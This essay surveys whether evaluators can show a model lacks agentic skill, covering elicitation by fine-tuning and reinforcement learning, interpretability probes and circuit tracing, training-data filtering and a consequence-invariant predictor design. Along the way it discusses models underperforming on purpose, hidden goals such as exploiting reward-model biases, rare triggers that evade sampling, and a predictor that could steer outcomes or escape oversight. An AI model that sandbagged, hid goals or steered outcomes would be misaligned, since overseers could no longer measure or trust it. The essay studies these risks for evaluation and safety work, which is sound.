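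Donoway and colleagues warn that the measure depends on the training method. It can also reflect changes in how the model formats its answers. A model may improve quickly at first only because it has learned to write "The answer is X", so they recommend scoring the answer alone.

A small EDL doesn't prove that the model already had the skill, since some new rules are very easy to learn. If the right answer is always the longer one, a model with no relevant skill will learn to pick it within a few examples. Evaluators can check for this by giving the same examples to an untrained network or a weaker model. If the comparison model improves just as fast, the examples were enough to teach the task. If it improves much more slowly, the tested model's earlier training contributed something, though perhaps only the ability to read the instructions. A weaker model that can already read the instructions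 is therefore a better comparison than an untrained one.

The number of training examples a model needs is useful evidence alongside that comparison. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) trained language models to match medical terms with their catalogue codes. The strongest predictor of fast learning was whether the model already knew the fact but did not reliably give it as its top answer.

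Transfer to other tasks is harder to attribute to what the model learned in the further training. If a model trained only on written mazes also becomes better at finding faults in programs, it can't have learned anything about programs from the mazes. It may have learned a general habit, such as writing out a plan first, but the knowledge that made the plan work must have come from elsewhere.

Evaluators can also avoid teaching a model the answers by withholding them from training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trains models with random rewards and proves that these rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must come from the model and the questions. A lack of improvement is much weaker evidence that the model does not have the capability, because random rewards don't direct training toward correct answers.

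### From watching video to moving a robot arm

Meta's V-JEPA 2 is a video predictor that could control a robot arm after a small amount of further training. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained it on images and over a million hours of internet video. Part of each video was hidden, and the model learned to predict an internal description of the missing part. At this stage it could not output an action or receive one as input, so no amount of sampling would have shown it controlling anything.

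The researchers then froze this model and trained a second network of about 300 million parameters on top of it. The new data was under 62 hours of video of a robot arm and the arm's recorded positions. None of it was labelled with a task, a reward or whether the attempt had succeeded. The second network learned to predict how the scene would change after a given movement.

To make the arm act, a researcher supplies a picture of the desired result. A search program proposes many movements, uses the network to predict the result of each, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the picture. The arm makes that movement and the search starts again.

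Assran and colleagues ran this system in two labs that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to copy robot movements:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 system | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
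| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The 62 hours of robot data was less than 0.01% of the hours of video, which suggests that the system learned much of what it needed from the video. But those 62 hours contain about 23,000 recorded movements, far more than the single example that unlocks a hidden skill in a language model. The system almost certainly learned the link between the arm's movements and their effects from the robot data.

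The comparison with Octo doesn't isolate the value of training on video, because Octo also works quite differently from the V-JEPA 2 system. Octo did worse even though it had trained on over a million robot recordings and then on the same collection of robot data. Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, also did worse than the V-JEPA 2 system after further training on that collection. In one lab, Cosmos never picked up and placed either object, while the V-JEPA 2 system placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, against 16 seconds for the V-JEPA 2 system, and searched a tenth as many options. A cleaner control would train the same second network on top of a video model that had not been trained on any video.

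The system transferred to new labs and objects, though always with the same type of arm. The researchers also helped it by supplying two intermediate pictures for picking and placing, switching between them after a fixed number of steps, and trying several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

The goal came from the pictures, and the search program chose the movements, so the experiment gives no reason to think that the video model has goals of its own. But it does refute the claim that V-JEPA 2 is incapable of agency because it only predicts video, provided that the effort allowed includes 62 hours of robot recordings and a planner.

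### Does reinforcement learning add skill to a language model?

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this training gives a model new abilities. It uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

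The trained models did better than the models they started from when each had one attempt at a problem, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made existing solutions more frequent but made some rare ones even rarer.

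Lucky guesses explain little of the base models' success. When the researchers read a base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school maths questions it had solved, they found at least one valid derivation for 24 of them. The base models received no worked examples and often wrote poorly formatted or nonsensical text, but they solved hard problems given enough attempts. A tester who saw only a few outputs would have badly underestimated them.

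Supervised training on a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, raised the success rate however many attempts the model was given, as we would expect if the model had learned something new.

Later work disputes how far the finding extends, especially to agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Their starting model had already been trained to follow instructions, so the experiment did not test a model trained only to predict text. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 within 64 attempts each, up from 77 before training. It gained five questions and lost one.

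Zhai and colleagues have only weak evidence for calling this a genuine expansion of what the agent can do. Three maths problems became solvable and three became unsolvable even though the training included no maths, so a few changes in either direction can arise by chance. Their claim that the expansion is specific to questions that need searches in sequence is also doubtful, because simpler questions with two independent searches gave the same result, with five gained and one lost.

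Whether training appears to add new abilities depends partly on how many attempts the base model gets. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 50% chance of failing 64 times in a row, so a problem that seems unsolvable after 64 attempts may only be rarely solved. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen, and presents this as evidence of new ability. But training could produce roughly the same pattern by making the model succeed eight times as often on hard problems it could already solve. Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up with trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

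A base model may also fail because it runs out of space before it finishes. To account for this, *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model completes eight answers and gets all of them wrong. By that standard, it finds that reinforcement learning rarely extends what a model can solve. Eight failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to 31%, so some of the gains it counts may be skills the base model already had.

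*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports opposing evidence that it calls "decisive", from an experiment that cost about three dollars. Success on one attempt rose by 2.1 points, while success within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The two percentages match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the decline may reflect a single problem.

The most useful recent results concern when each side is right. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly trained predictor raised its success rate both on a single attempt and within 32 attempts. When applied after supervised fine-tuning, it raised single-attempt success but lowered success within 32 attempts. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning can teach a model new combinations of skills if it already has the individual skills, and otherwise only strengthens what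 the model can already do.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) offers a simple explanation for why training finds some rare abilities and misses others. In its training method, a model makes a group of attempts at each problem and learns from the differences between them, so it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and each group has eight, about 8 groups in 1,000 will contain a success. If it succeeds once in a million, 1,000 groups will almost certainly contain none. In the paper's small artificial world, training discovered a new action once enough groups were expected to contain a success, and below that threshold it only reinforced existing habits. The paper's formula did not predict results for new model sizes, so it is not yet a reliable way to forecast what a large model will learn.

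*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that researchers still debate whether reinforcement learning adds new skills or only makes a model use existing ones more often. The evidence on maths fits the second view, held by Yue and colleagues, fairly well, but the evidence on agents is too weak to settle the matter. Under either view, a few failed samples don't show that a model is incapable of a task. If reinforcement learning only makes existing skills more frequent, the base model already had the skill and sampling missed it. If it adds skills, a model that failed before can succeed after further training.

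For the same reason, some failed training runs reveal little. If none of the model's attempts succeeded, reinforcement learning had no successes to reinforce, and the run was in effect a large sampling test.

### Can evaluators set an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can't establish that a model lacks a capability. Evaluators have no principled way to know whether they have brought out a model's best performance, and more training or a new scaffold may bring out abilities they missed. Fine-tuning doesn't solve this for skills that people lack, because nobody has examples to train on. A model might, for instance, find a kind of security flaw that no human has discovered.

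*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is more hopeful. It accepts that no team can match everything the research community might invent, but argues that developers can bound what a model will do in a fixed deployment, where the model and its surroundings stay the same. They can then repeat the test as methods improve, as long as the software remains secure on their servers.

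Fine-tuning can supply such a bound if two conditions hold. The training signal must give a model a lower reward or a higher error when it performs worse than it can, and the training must then remove that underperformance. Redwood Research discusses these conditions mainly for models that fail on purpose, but it worries more about what it calls "boring failures", which require no such intent.

The training signal can fail to penalise underperformance in several ways. If human demonstrators are worse at a task than the model could be, the model gets the lowest error by copying them perfectly, which hides the rest of its ability. Human graders may be unable to tell an excellent answer from a good one. The best strategy for a model may be one that no person would use. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did, and training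 them to imitate people could remove that advantage.

This is a particular concern for a bare predictor, because training it on more human examples would reinforce its tendency to imitate people, even at things people do badly.

Even with a good training signal, training may not remove the problem. Demonstrations are expensive, so developers may have too few. A failure that affects only a few tasks in a large training set barely changes the average error, so training may leave it in place. Some skills may develop while a model works on something for weeks, and training on short examples might never produce them. In reinforcement learning, the model may never try the strategy that would have worked.

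Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. Zhai and colleagues trained a second copy of their model on 200 expert demonstrations of the same problems. On questions that needed searches in sequence, it solved 73 of 100 within 64 attempts, while the original model solved 77. It solved three questions that the original had failed and failed seven that the original had solved. With so few changes, chance could explain the decline, but an evaluator can't assume that the trained model is at least as capable as the original.

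A model can also fail for the ordinary reason that its training tasks differ from the test. If evaluators train it on five of ten tasks, it may still underperform on the other five for reasons the training did not address. A model that has only copied expert demonstrations has not practiced recovering from its own mistakes, which it will need to do when it acts alone.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess the misuse of an existing model if they were better than any attacker at bringing out its skills. Redwood Research says that how well elicitation works is ultimately a messy empirical question, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. Redwood's conditions are realistic for tasks that people can demonstrate and a program can check, such as booking a flight or repairing a known fault. For these tasks, a well-run fine-tuning test can support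 a claim about the limit of a model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart's objection still holds for skills that people cannot demonstrate or judge.

### What a failed training run supports

Suppose the developers of a text predictor train it on 500 records of competent coding sessions. They try several training settings, add a week of reinforcement learning, and then test the model on 299 new tasks drawn at random from the family they care about. If it fails all of them, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the trained model's success rate on such tasks is below 1%.

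To draw a conclusion about the original model, developers also need reason to think that the training would have brought out the skill if the model had it. The best evidence would be that the same training reliably reveals the skill in a similar model that has it but does not show it at first. Developers should also check whether the model learned the training examples, whether any attempt during reinforcement learning succeeded, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, which would include the assumption that training would have revealed the skill.

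If the checks come out well, the developers can claim that nobody is likely to make the model do these tasks with about 500 examples, these training methods and this much computing power. That claim doesn't cover a rival with 50,000 examples, or anyone who later finds a method that needs only 50.

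## Can looking inside the model show that agency is absent?

Prompting, broader tests and fine-tuning all assess a model through its outputs. An evaluator with white-box access can also study its weights and its internal activity, the numbers the network computes as it turns a prompt into an output. If agentic capabilities require some recognisable internal mechanism, a thorough search that found none would be evidence that the capabilities are absent and not just hidden.

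### What to look for

A system that plans needs a representation of a goal, a way to evaluate the future states its actions could lead to, and a mechanism that selects its outputs by those expected results. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) use a similar test in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. One of these alone is not enough. The Othello model, for instance, represents the board, but it could do that without comparing possible futures.

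To show that a model doesn't plan, researchers would need to rule out any one of the three on every prompt the claim covers. A model that never plans may still act competently from habit, by responding to each situation as a skilled person would. A scaffold can also supply whatever the model lacks, as a goal picture and a search program did for the video predictor V-JEPA 2. So even if researchers conclusively found that a predictor contains no planning machinery, they would have learned mostly about what the model does by itself.

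### A network that pushes boxes

Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. The network was trained by reinforcement learning over 250 million moves, so it was an agent rather than a predictor. Nobody had built a planner or a model of the game into it, but it solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before moving. The researchers asked whether it was planning or only following learned habits.

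They began with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property off a model's internal activity. They used the probes to predict, for each square of the grid, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 parameters and took as input only the activity at that square.

The probes did far better than similar ones that were given the board instead of the network's activity, so the network had already computed much of its route. The comparison matters because a powerful enough probe could compute the route from the board by itself, and would then detect a "plan" in a network that had none.

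The decoded directions form paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes a longer path replaces a short one that turns out to be blocked. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, the decoded plan became more accurate.

A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Bush and colleagues changed the network's activity directly. They built 200 levels for walking and 200 for pushing a box, each with a long route and a short one that the network normally takes. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the network's last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of the walking levels and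 pushed the box along it in 80.6% of the box levels. With patterns from untrained probes, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

This is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples in which the decoded plan improves. The researchers also had a great advantage because they knew the game's rules and goal and could guess that the network would store its plan square by square. Nobody has comparable guesses for a predictor trained on the open web.

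### A rhyme chosen in advance

Circuit tracing needs fewer guesses. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used it on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a stand-in for part of the network. The stand-in consists of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as a place or a rhyme. For a given prompt, they traced how features influenced other features and the output. This gave them a hypothesis about the original model, which they tested by strengthening or suppressing the same features in that model.

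In one case the model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Although the model produces one token at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it needed a rhyme. These features also influenced words in the middle of the line, such as the "like" that introduced a comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

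A finished couplet looks the same whether the model chose its last word before or after the others, so reading sampled poems would not have revealed the plan.

The model represented a future outcome, and that representation shaped what it wrote. Lindsey and colleagues point out that it considered more than one candidate, but they did not show that it compared the lines each candidate would lead to, as Bush and colleagues' test requires. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also trained to be an assistant, not just to predict text. A model trained only to predict text could plausibly learn to do the same thing, because guessing a poet's rhyme early makes the rest of the line easier to predict, but there is little evidence for this. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier work that found no sign of planning in small language models and only tentative signs that larger ones look further ahead.

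### Whose goal is it?

A goal found inside a predictor may belong to a character the predictor is writing about. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that giving a character an objective in a prompt does not by itself give that objective to the model that generates the character's actions. A predictor continuing a spy novel may well represent what the spy wants, and changing that representation may change what the spy does next, much as changing the Sokoban network's plan changed the player's route. Such a result would show that the model has agentic skill, but not that it has a goal of its own.

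A representation that stayed active whichever character the model was writing would be better evidence. Lindsey and colleagues found something close to this in a model with a known hidden goal of exploiting biases in the systems that score models' answers during training. Features for those biases were active in every dialogue between a user and the assistant, even when the biases were irrelevant. But the features that mark such a dialogue fed directly into them, so the goal was probably tied to the assistant character and might not appear when the model continues some other kind of document.

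Asking the model about its plans is much easier than looking inside, but less reliable. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a model is told to choose a secret number and reply only "DONE". If the program running the model always picks the most likely token through the "DONE" reply, the model's internal state at that point is identical in every run. If the program then samples the final answer at random, the model may reveal a 3 in one run and a 7 in the next, so it can't have settled on either number before it was asked to reveal one. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described carrying the one, the standard school method, but tracing its internal computation showed that it had estimated the rough total and worked out the last digit in parallel.

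### When a search finds nothing

The planning studies show that particular mechanisms exist in particular networks. Concluding that a mechanism is absent is much harder, because researchers who find nothing may have looked in the wrong place. In the couplet, changing the planned-word features had an effect only at the line break, so a researcher who had tried every other token in the poem would have missed the plan.

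Researchers who find no sign of agency inside a model may also have looked for the wrong thing. A simple probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, and a probe for one concept will not detect another. A probe for goals also depends on how someone has defined a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a classifier that learned to distinguish the activity of models trained with sparse feedback from that of models trained with frequent feedback, on the theory that sparse feedback produces goal-directedness. If this classifier found no goal-directedness in a predictor, we would learn only that the predictor's activity looks more like that of the models trained with frequent feedback.

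Circuit tracing avoids some of these problems, but it often fails. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found features representing a planned word in about half of the poems, and can't say whether the model wrote the others without planning or their tool lacked the right features. The tool also doesn't explain attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens. In one example, an important step ran through attention, so the tool missed it. They conclude that finding no problem in a model with their methods would support only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

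If tracing a prompt would reveal an existing agentic mechanism a quarter of the time, one unsuccessful search would lower the probability that the model has such a mechanism from 50% to 43%. If the mechanism runs mainly through attention, searches on other prompts would add almost no evidence, because tracing would miss it every time.

As with sampling and fine-tuning, a negative result is much more informative if the same search reliably finds the skill in a similar model known to have it.

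Every method that reads internal activity has a more basic limit. A network produces activity only in response to some input, so a skill that depends on a trigger may leave no trace unless the trigger is present. Evaluators could probably learn little about how well a language model plays chess from its activity while it continues a recipe. Looking inside can reveal a skill that the model is using but that its output doesn't show, as with the rhyme. But if none of the prompts lead the model to use a skill, evaluators can miss it, just as they can with sampling.

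### A probe of known quality

Srivastava, who proved how badly sampling can miss a rare trigger, also proved a theorem about probes. The probe uses the model's activity on an input to predict whether the trigger is present. Its quality γ is the share of trigger inputs it flags, plus the share of other inputs it correctly leaves unflagged, minus 1. A probe that is right on 75% of each group has a quality of 0.5, and one that guesses at random has a quality of 0.

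Suppose evaluators want to estimate how often a model will act as an agent in deployment. They want an error of at most ε, with a probability of at most η that the estimate is further off. According to the theorem, it is enough to have

(18 / (γ²ε²)) · ln(12/η)

inputs from deployment, and as many from testing. With a quality of 0.5 and both ε and η at 0.05, this is about 158,000 of each. The trigger's rarity in testing doesn't appear in the formula, which would make this a large improvement on sampling.

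Part of the argument is sound. If the probe flags a share q of deployment inputs and has a false-alarm rate of f, the share that contain the trigger is (q − f)/γ. If the probe above flags 30% of inputs, about 10% contain the trigger.

The proof fails at the next step, which is to estimate what the model does when the trigger is present. Suppose evaluators use the same probe, the trigger appears in 10% of inputs in both testing and deployment, and the model acts as an agent exactly when the trigger is present. The right answer is 10%, but Srivastava's corrected estimate converges to about −3%, so collecting more samples does not fix the error. The figure of 158,000 is therefore unproven.

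If evaluators could watch what the model did on deployment inputs, they wouldn't need the probe. They could count how often the model acted as an agent, and 738 inputs would give the same accuracy. The probe would be most useful before release, when evaluators have realistic inputs but can't see the model's behaviour on them. They would then have to learn what the trigger does from test inputs. If 1 test input in 100,000 contains the trigger, 158,000 test inputs will include only one or two that do, among about 39,500 false alarms.

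The theorem also assumes that evaluators know how accurate the probe is, and a small error in their estimate can change the conclusion. If the probe flags 25% of deployment inputs and evaluators believe its false-alarm rate is 25%, the trigger appears to be absent. But if the false-alarm rate is actually 20%, about 9% of the inputs contain the trigger.

Evaluators need examples of the model using a skill to measure how often a probe detects it, and they have none for a capability nobody has observed. They could fine-tune a copy of the model until it has the skill and test the probe on the copy, but the training may have created internal mechanisms unlike any in the original. Samples from deployment are also hard to get before a model is deployed. Srivastava allows for a substitute set of inputs, but any difference between these and the deployment inputs can add to the error.

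Even with a perfect probe used this way, evaluators would learn only how often the trigger will come up in a particular deployment. If it never will, that supports the claim that the model will not act as an agent there, but someone else could still supply the trigger.

### Does a world model give an agent away?

Evaluators might instead look for something that every capable agent must have. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of long tasks must contain an accurate model of its environment. This world model is a set of estimates of how likely each next state is, given the current state and the agent's action.

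This can be shown by recovering the world model from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on some unknown share of pushes. It is offered two tasks, and its first action shows which one it has chosen. One task is for the door to open at most k times in the next 100 pushes, and the other is for it to open more than k times. A competent robot picks the task that is more likely to succeed, so it picks "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. If it switches when k is around 30, we can infer from its choices that a push works about 30% of the time.

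The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach. Suppose that on every goal made of up to n sub-goals, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Then the error in the recovered estimate of a probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an agent does at least 90% as well as the best possible agent on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, a true probability of 30% can be recovered to within 7 percentage points.

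Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered model had a low average error even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. The extension also requires competence at far fewer goals.

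The theorem offers one way to argue for absence. If a model has no accurate information about what actions do in some environment, it can't reliably pursue goals that take many steps there without learning more first. For example, a text predictor with no information about what an operating system's commands do could not use them to manage a server. But evaluators would have to show that the information is missing, and poor answers may again result from the prompt. An agent can also satisfy the theorem without information about rare events. And Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

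The argument rarely applies to a good predictor, which probably has a world model too. Predicting the next frame of a video requires some knowledge of how objects move. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people already use the term "world model" for generative video models and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues describe passive oracles, which answer questions without acting, as "essentially world models". Finding a world model therefore doesn't distinguish an agent from a predictor. Their theorem also shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

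An accurate world model in a predictor is evidence that someone could make the predictor act as an agent. Richens and colleagues point out that such a world model is enough to work out a good course of action for any well-defined objective, without further experience of the environment. A developer would mainly have to add a goal and a search program, as Meta's researchers did for their robot arm.

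### Estimates and proofs from the weights

The weights are the same whatever the prompt, so an analysis of them could in principle cover inputs that nobody has tried. This can help a great deal in Srivastava's cryptographic example, where each input has two parts and the trigger is present when a secret scrambling function turns the second part into the first. The function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A tester who sees only outputs will almost never hit a matching pair. Srivastava notes that anyone who can compute the function could choose any second part and scramble it to get a working trigger. The model itself has to compute the function, so an evaluator with the weights could do this too, but would first have to recognise the function among everything else the network does.

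Evaluators could also estimate how often a behaviour occurs without ever producing it. Wu and Hilton tried to do this by modelling a network's internal activity. Not having to produce the behaviour is an advantage when no feasible search would find an input that triggers it, but in their tiny models their method did worse than searching.

A proof would be stronger than an estimate. For a tiny network, the simplest proof is to run it on every possible input. A network that picks the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has about 17 million possible inputs, which a computer can check quickly. A language model has far too many to check one by one, so a proof has to use some understanding of how the network works to cover many inputs at once.

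Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They proved lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers (small relatives of the networks behind chatbots) that had learned to pick the largest number in a short list. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. They identified a key obstacle: each part of the explanation leaves small errors with no apparent pattern, and these add up through the network. A modern language model has many more layers through which such errors could accumulate.

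A bound on average accuracy also could not prove that a capability is absent. A network that provably picks the right number for 99% of the 17 million lists could still do anything on the other 170,000. To show that a predictor lacks an agentic capability, a proof would have to cover rare inputs too, and it would need a mathematical definition of the capability. Picking the largest number is easy to define, but booking a flight on the open web depends on websites that no one has fully described.

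## Can the way a model was trained show that it is not an agent?

A model's developers know how they trained it, which no test of the finished model can fully reveal. They might use this knowledge to argue that the training data contained nothing from which the model could have learned agentic skills, or that the training objective would not have led it to acquire goals. The first argument is about capabilities and the second is about goals, so developers who succeed with one still have to make the other.

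The argument from training data is easy to make for some predictors. If a model was trained only on weather measurements, its data contained no requests, plans or flight bookings, so we can conclude without sampling it that it can't book a flight. Even then, a program could steer a balloon by using the model to predict the wind at each altitude and choosing the altitude with the most helpful wind. The argument is much harder to make for a model trained on the open web, because its developers have to remove the relevant text and then show that they removed enough.

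### Removing a subject from the data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biological knowledge related to weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and filtered the data for some of them. The filter used a list of technical terms that another language model had drawn from about 24,000 documents on the subject. The strict version removed every document containing two or more of the terms, which was about 8% of the main training documents and 9% of the smaller, higher-quality set for the final stage. A looser version used a classifier to review the documents flagged in the final stage and restored about half of them.

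The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. They did no better than chance on questions about biological threats when they had to judge each possible answer separately. The researchers chose this format, among others, because ordinary multiple-choice tests can be misleading. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-option test.

They also treated the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on a chosen subject. In black-box tests, the resulting model showed about as little knowledge as the filtered ones. The researchers then trained both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The circuit-broken model quickly recovered its knowledge of biological threats, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. So two models can perform similarly in tests even though one still has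 the knowledge and the other never learned it. In this case, an evaluator could have told them apart by their training history.

The filtered models also substantially resisted training on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats, over roughly 10,000 steps. This was the longest attack the researchers tried, and more than ten times what the safeguards they compared with could withstand. Still, it used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training and took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect getting good training text to be the greater obstacle, since the dataset and tests they used reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

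The filtered models lacked the information but could still use it once someone supplied it. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the summary of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when that summary was in the prompt.

### Can a filter remove agency?

Most text comes from people pursuing some goal. Recipes, repair manuals, meeting minutes and many travel forum posts state a goal and the steps that lead to it, in order. A list of technical terms would not pick out this material, and a filter that removed all of it would leave too little text to train a useful language model.

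O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as writing toxic text. They note that models other teams trained on data filtered to remove harmful content were sometimes less robust to certain attacks than unfiltered models. They acknowledge that their view is speculative, but it fits agentic skill quite well. A filter could remove precise knowledge such as operating system commands, but not the habit of breaking a job into steps and checking each one, because examples of that habit are everywhere.

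The evidence on propensities is mixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which measured propensities rather than capabilities, reports that removing text about AI from the training data led to less misaligned behaviour, so filtering can weaken a propensity. But adding examples of AI systems behaving well worked far better than filtering. Adding documents that depicted misaligned AI systems modestly raised the rate of misaligned answers on one set of questions, from 45% to 51%.

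Developers could still filter more narrowly, by removing every log of commands and every record of an AI system using tools. They would then have good reason to say that their predictor had never learned those formats. But a scaffold can put a manual in the prompt, much as the researchers supplied the missing facts about biology. A predictor that can follow written instructions might then use commands that were absent from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested only single questions, so their results don't show whether this would work over a long task.

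### An objective with no stake in the outcome

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes two ways ordinary training may give a model goals nobody chose. A model may pick up human drives by imitating human text, and may learn to seek approval because its developers reward answers users like. The July 2026 version of Bengio and colleagues' *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes a training process meant to avoid both.

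They begin by labelling every claim in the data with its source. Measurements, proven theorems and program outputs go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that someone said something. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record is true even though the claim is false. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on that text would start to repeat the claim, whereas a model trained on labelled records would only learn more about the people who make it.

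The predictor also has to estimate whether each claim is true, because a claim's truth may explain why someone made it. Users can then ask how likely something is to be true, rather than what a person would write next. So far, the labelling process has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm.

The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each statement given a starting set of beliefs and all the data. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well and started out equally plausible, but one gives a drug an 80% chance of working and the other gives it 20%. The posterior is 50%. A predictor that matches it reports 50% and has no drive to run an experiment to find out which theory is right. The training objective measures how far the predictor's answers are from the posterior, and it reaches zero only when the answers match the posterior on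 every query.

A training process is consequence invariant if it never rewards a model for the effects of its deployed outputs. Suppose a model forecasts share prices and its forecasts move the market. If its developers kept adjusting it according to how its published forecasts turned out, it could improve its score by making self-fulfilling forecasts. Under consequence invariance, the model trains on a fixed set of past data. Its developers may record what happens after deployment for use in a later training run, but they may not use those records to adjust or select the current model.

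Bengio and colleagues express this as a mathematical symmetry. In a simplified version of their example, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. Publishing any forecast between 25% and 75% makes it come true, so accuracy doesn't determine which one to publish. A predictor with a hidden preference for the number 5 could forecast "up" below 5 and "down" above it. But nothing in the data distinguishes up from down, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat them as mirror images. If it gives "up" a 60% probability at −3, it must give "down" a 60% probability at 3, and at 0 it must give each direction 50%. It therefore can't steer the number to 5 from both above and below. It could still steer the number back to 0, because forecasting "up" below 0 and "down" above it fits the symmetry.

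The training process only has to treat a predictor and its mirror image alike, and a half-trained predictor may still be biased in one direction through ordinary error. Training must also prepare the predictor for questions about its own influence, such as how likely an event would be if the predictor gave a particular answer. Fornasiere and colleagues say ensuring accurate answers to such questions remains an open problem.

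### A bound on dangerous predictors

A network with random weights has no coherent goals, and according to LawZero's researchers, neither does the posterior. Training moves the network from random weights towards the posterior through a huge number of intermediate predictors, and in practice stops before getting there. Bengio and colleagues' main theorem is about the chance that one of these predictors is dangerous.

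The designers name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor estimates would raise the odds of that event too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would still raise the event's log-odds (the logarithm of its odds) by more than a set threshold, compared with withholding every answer. To raise them that much, the predictor would typically have to underestimate the harm on many separate queries.

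Next, Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors into bands with similar values of the training objective, or loss. Two quantities then matter:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random;
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band.

At every step of training, the theorem says,

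P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

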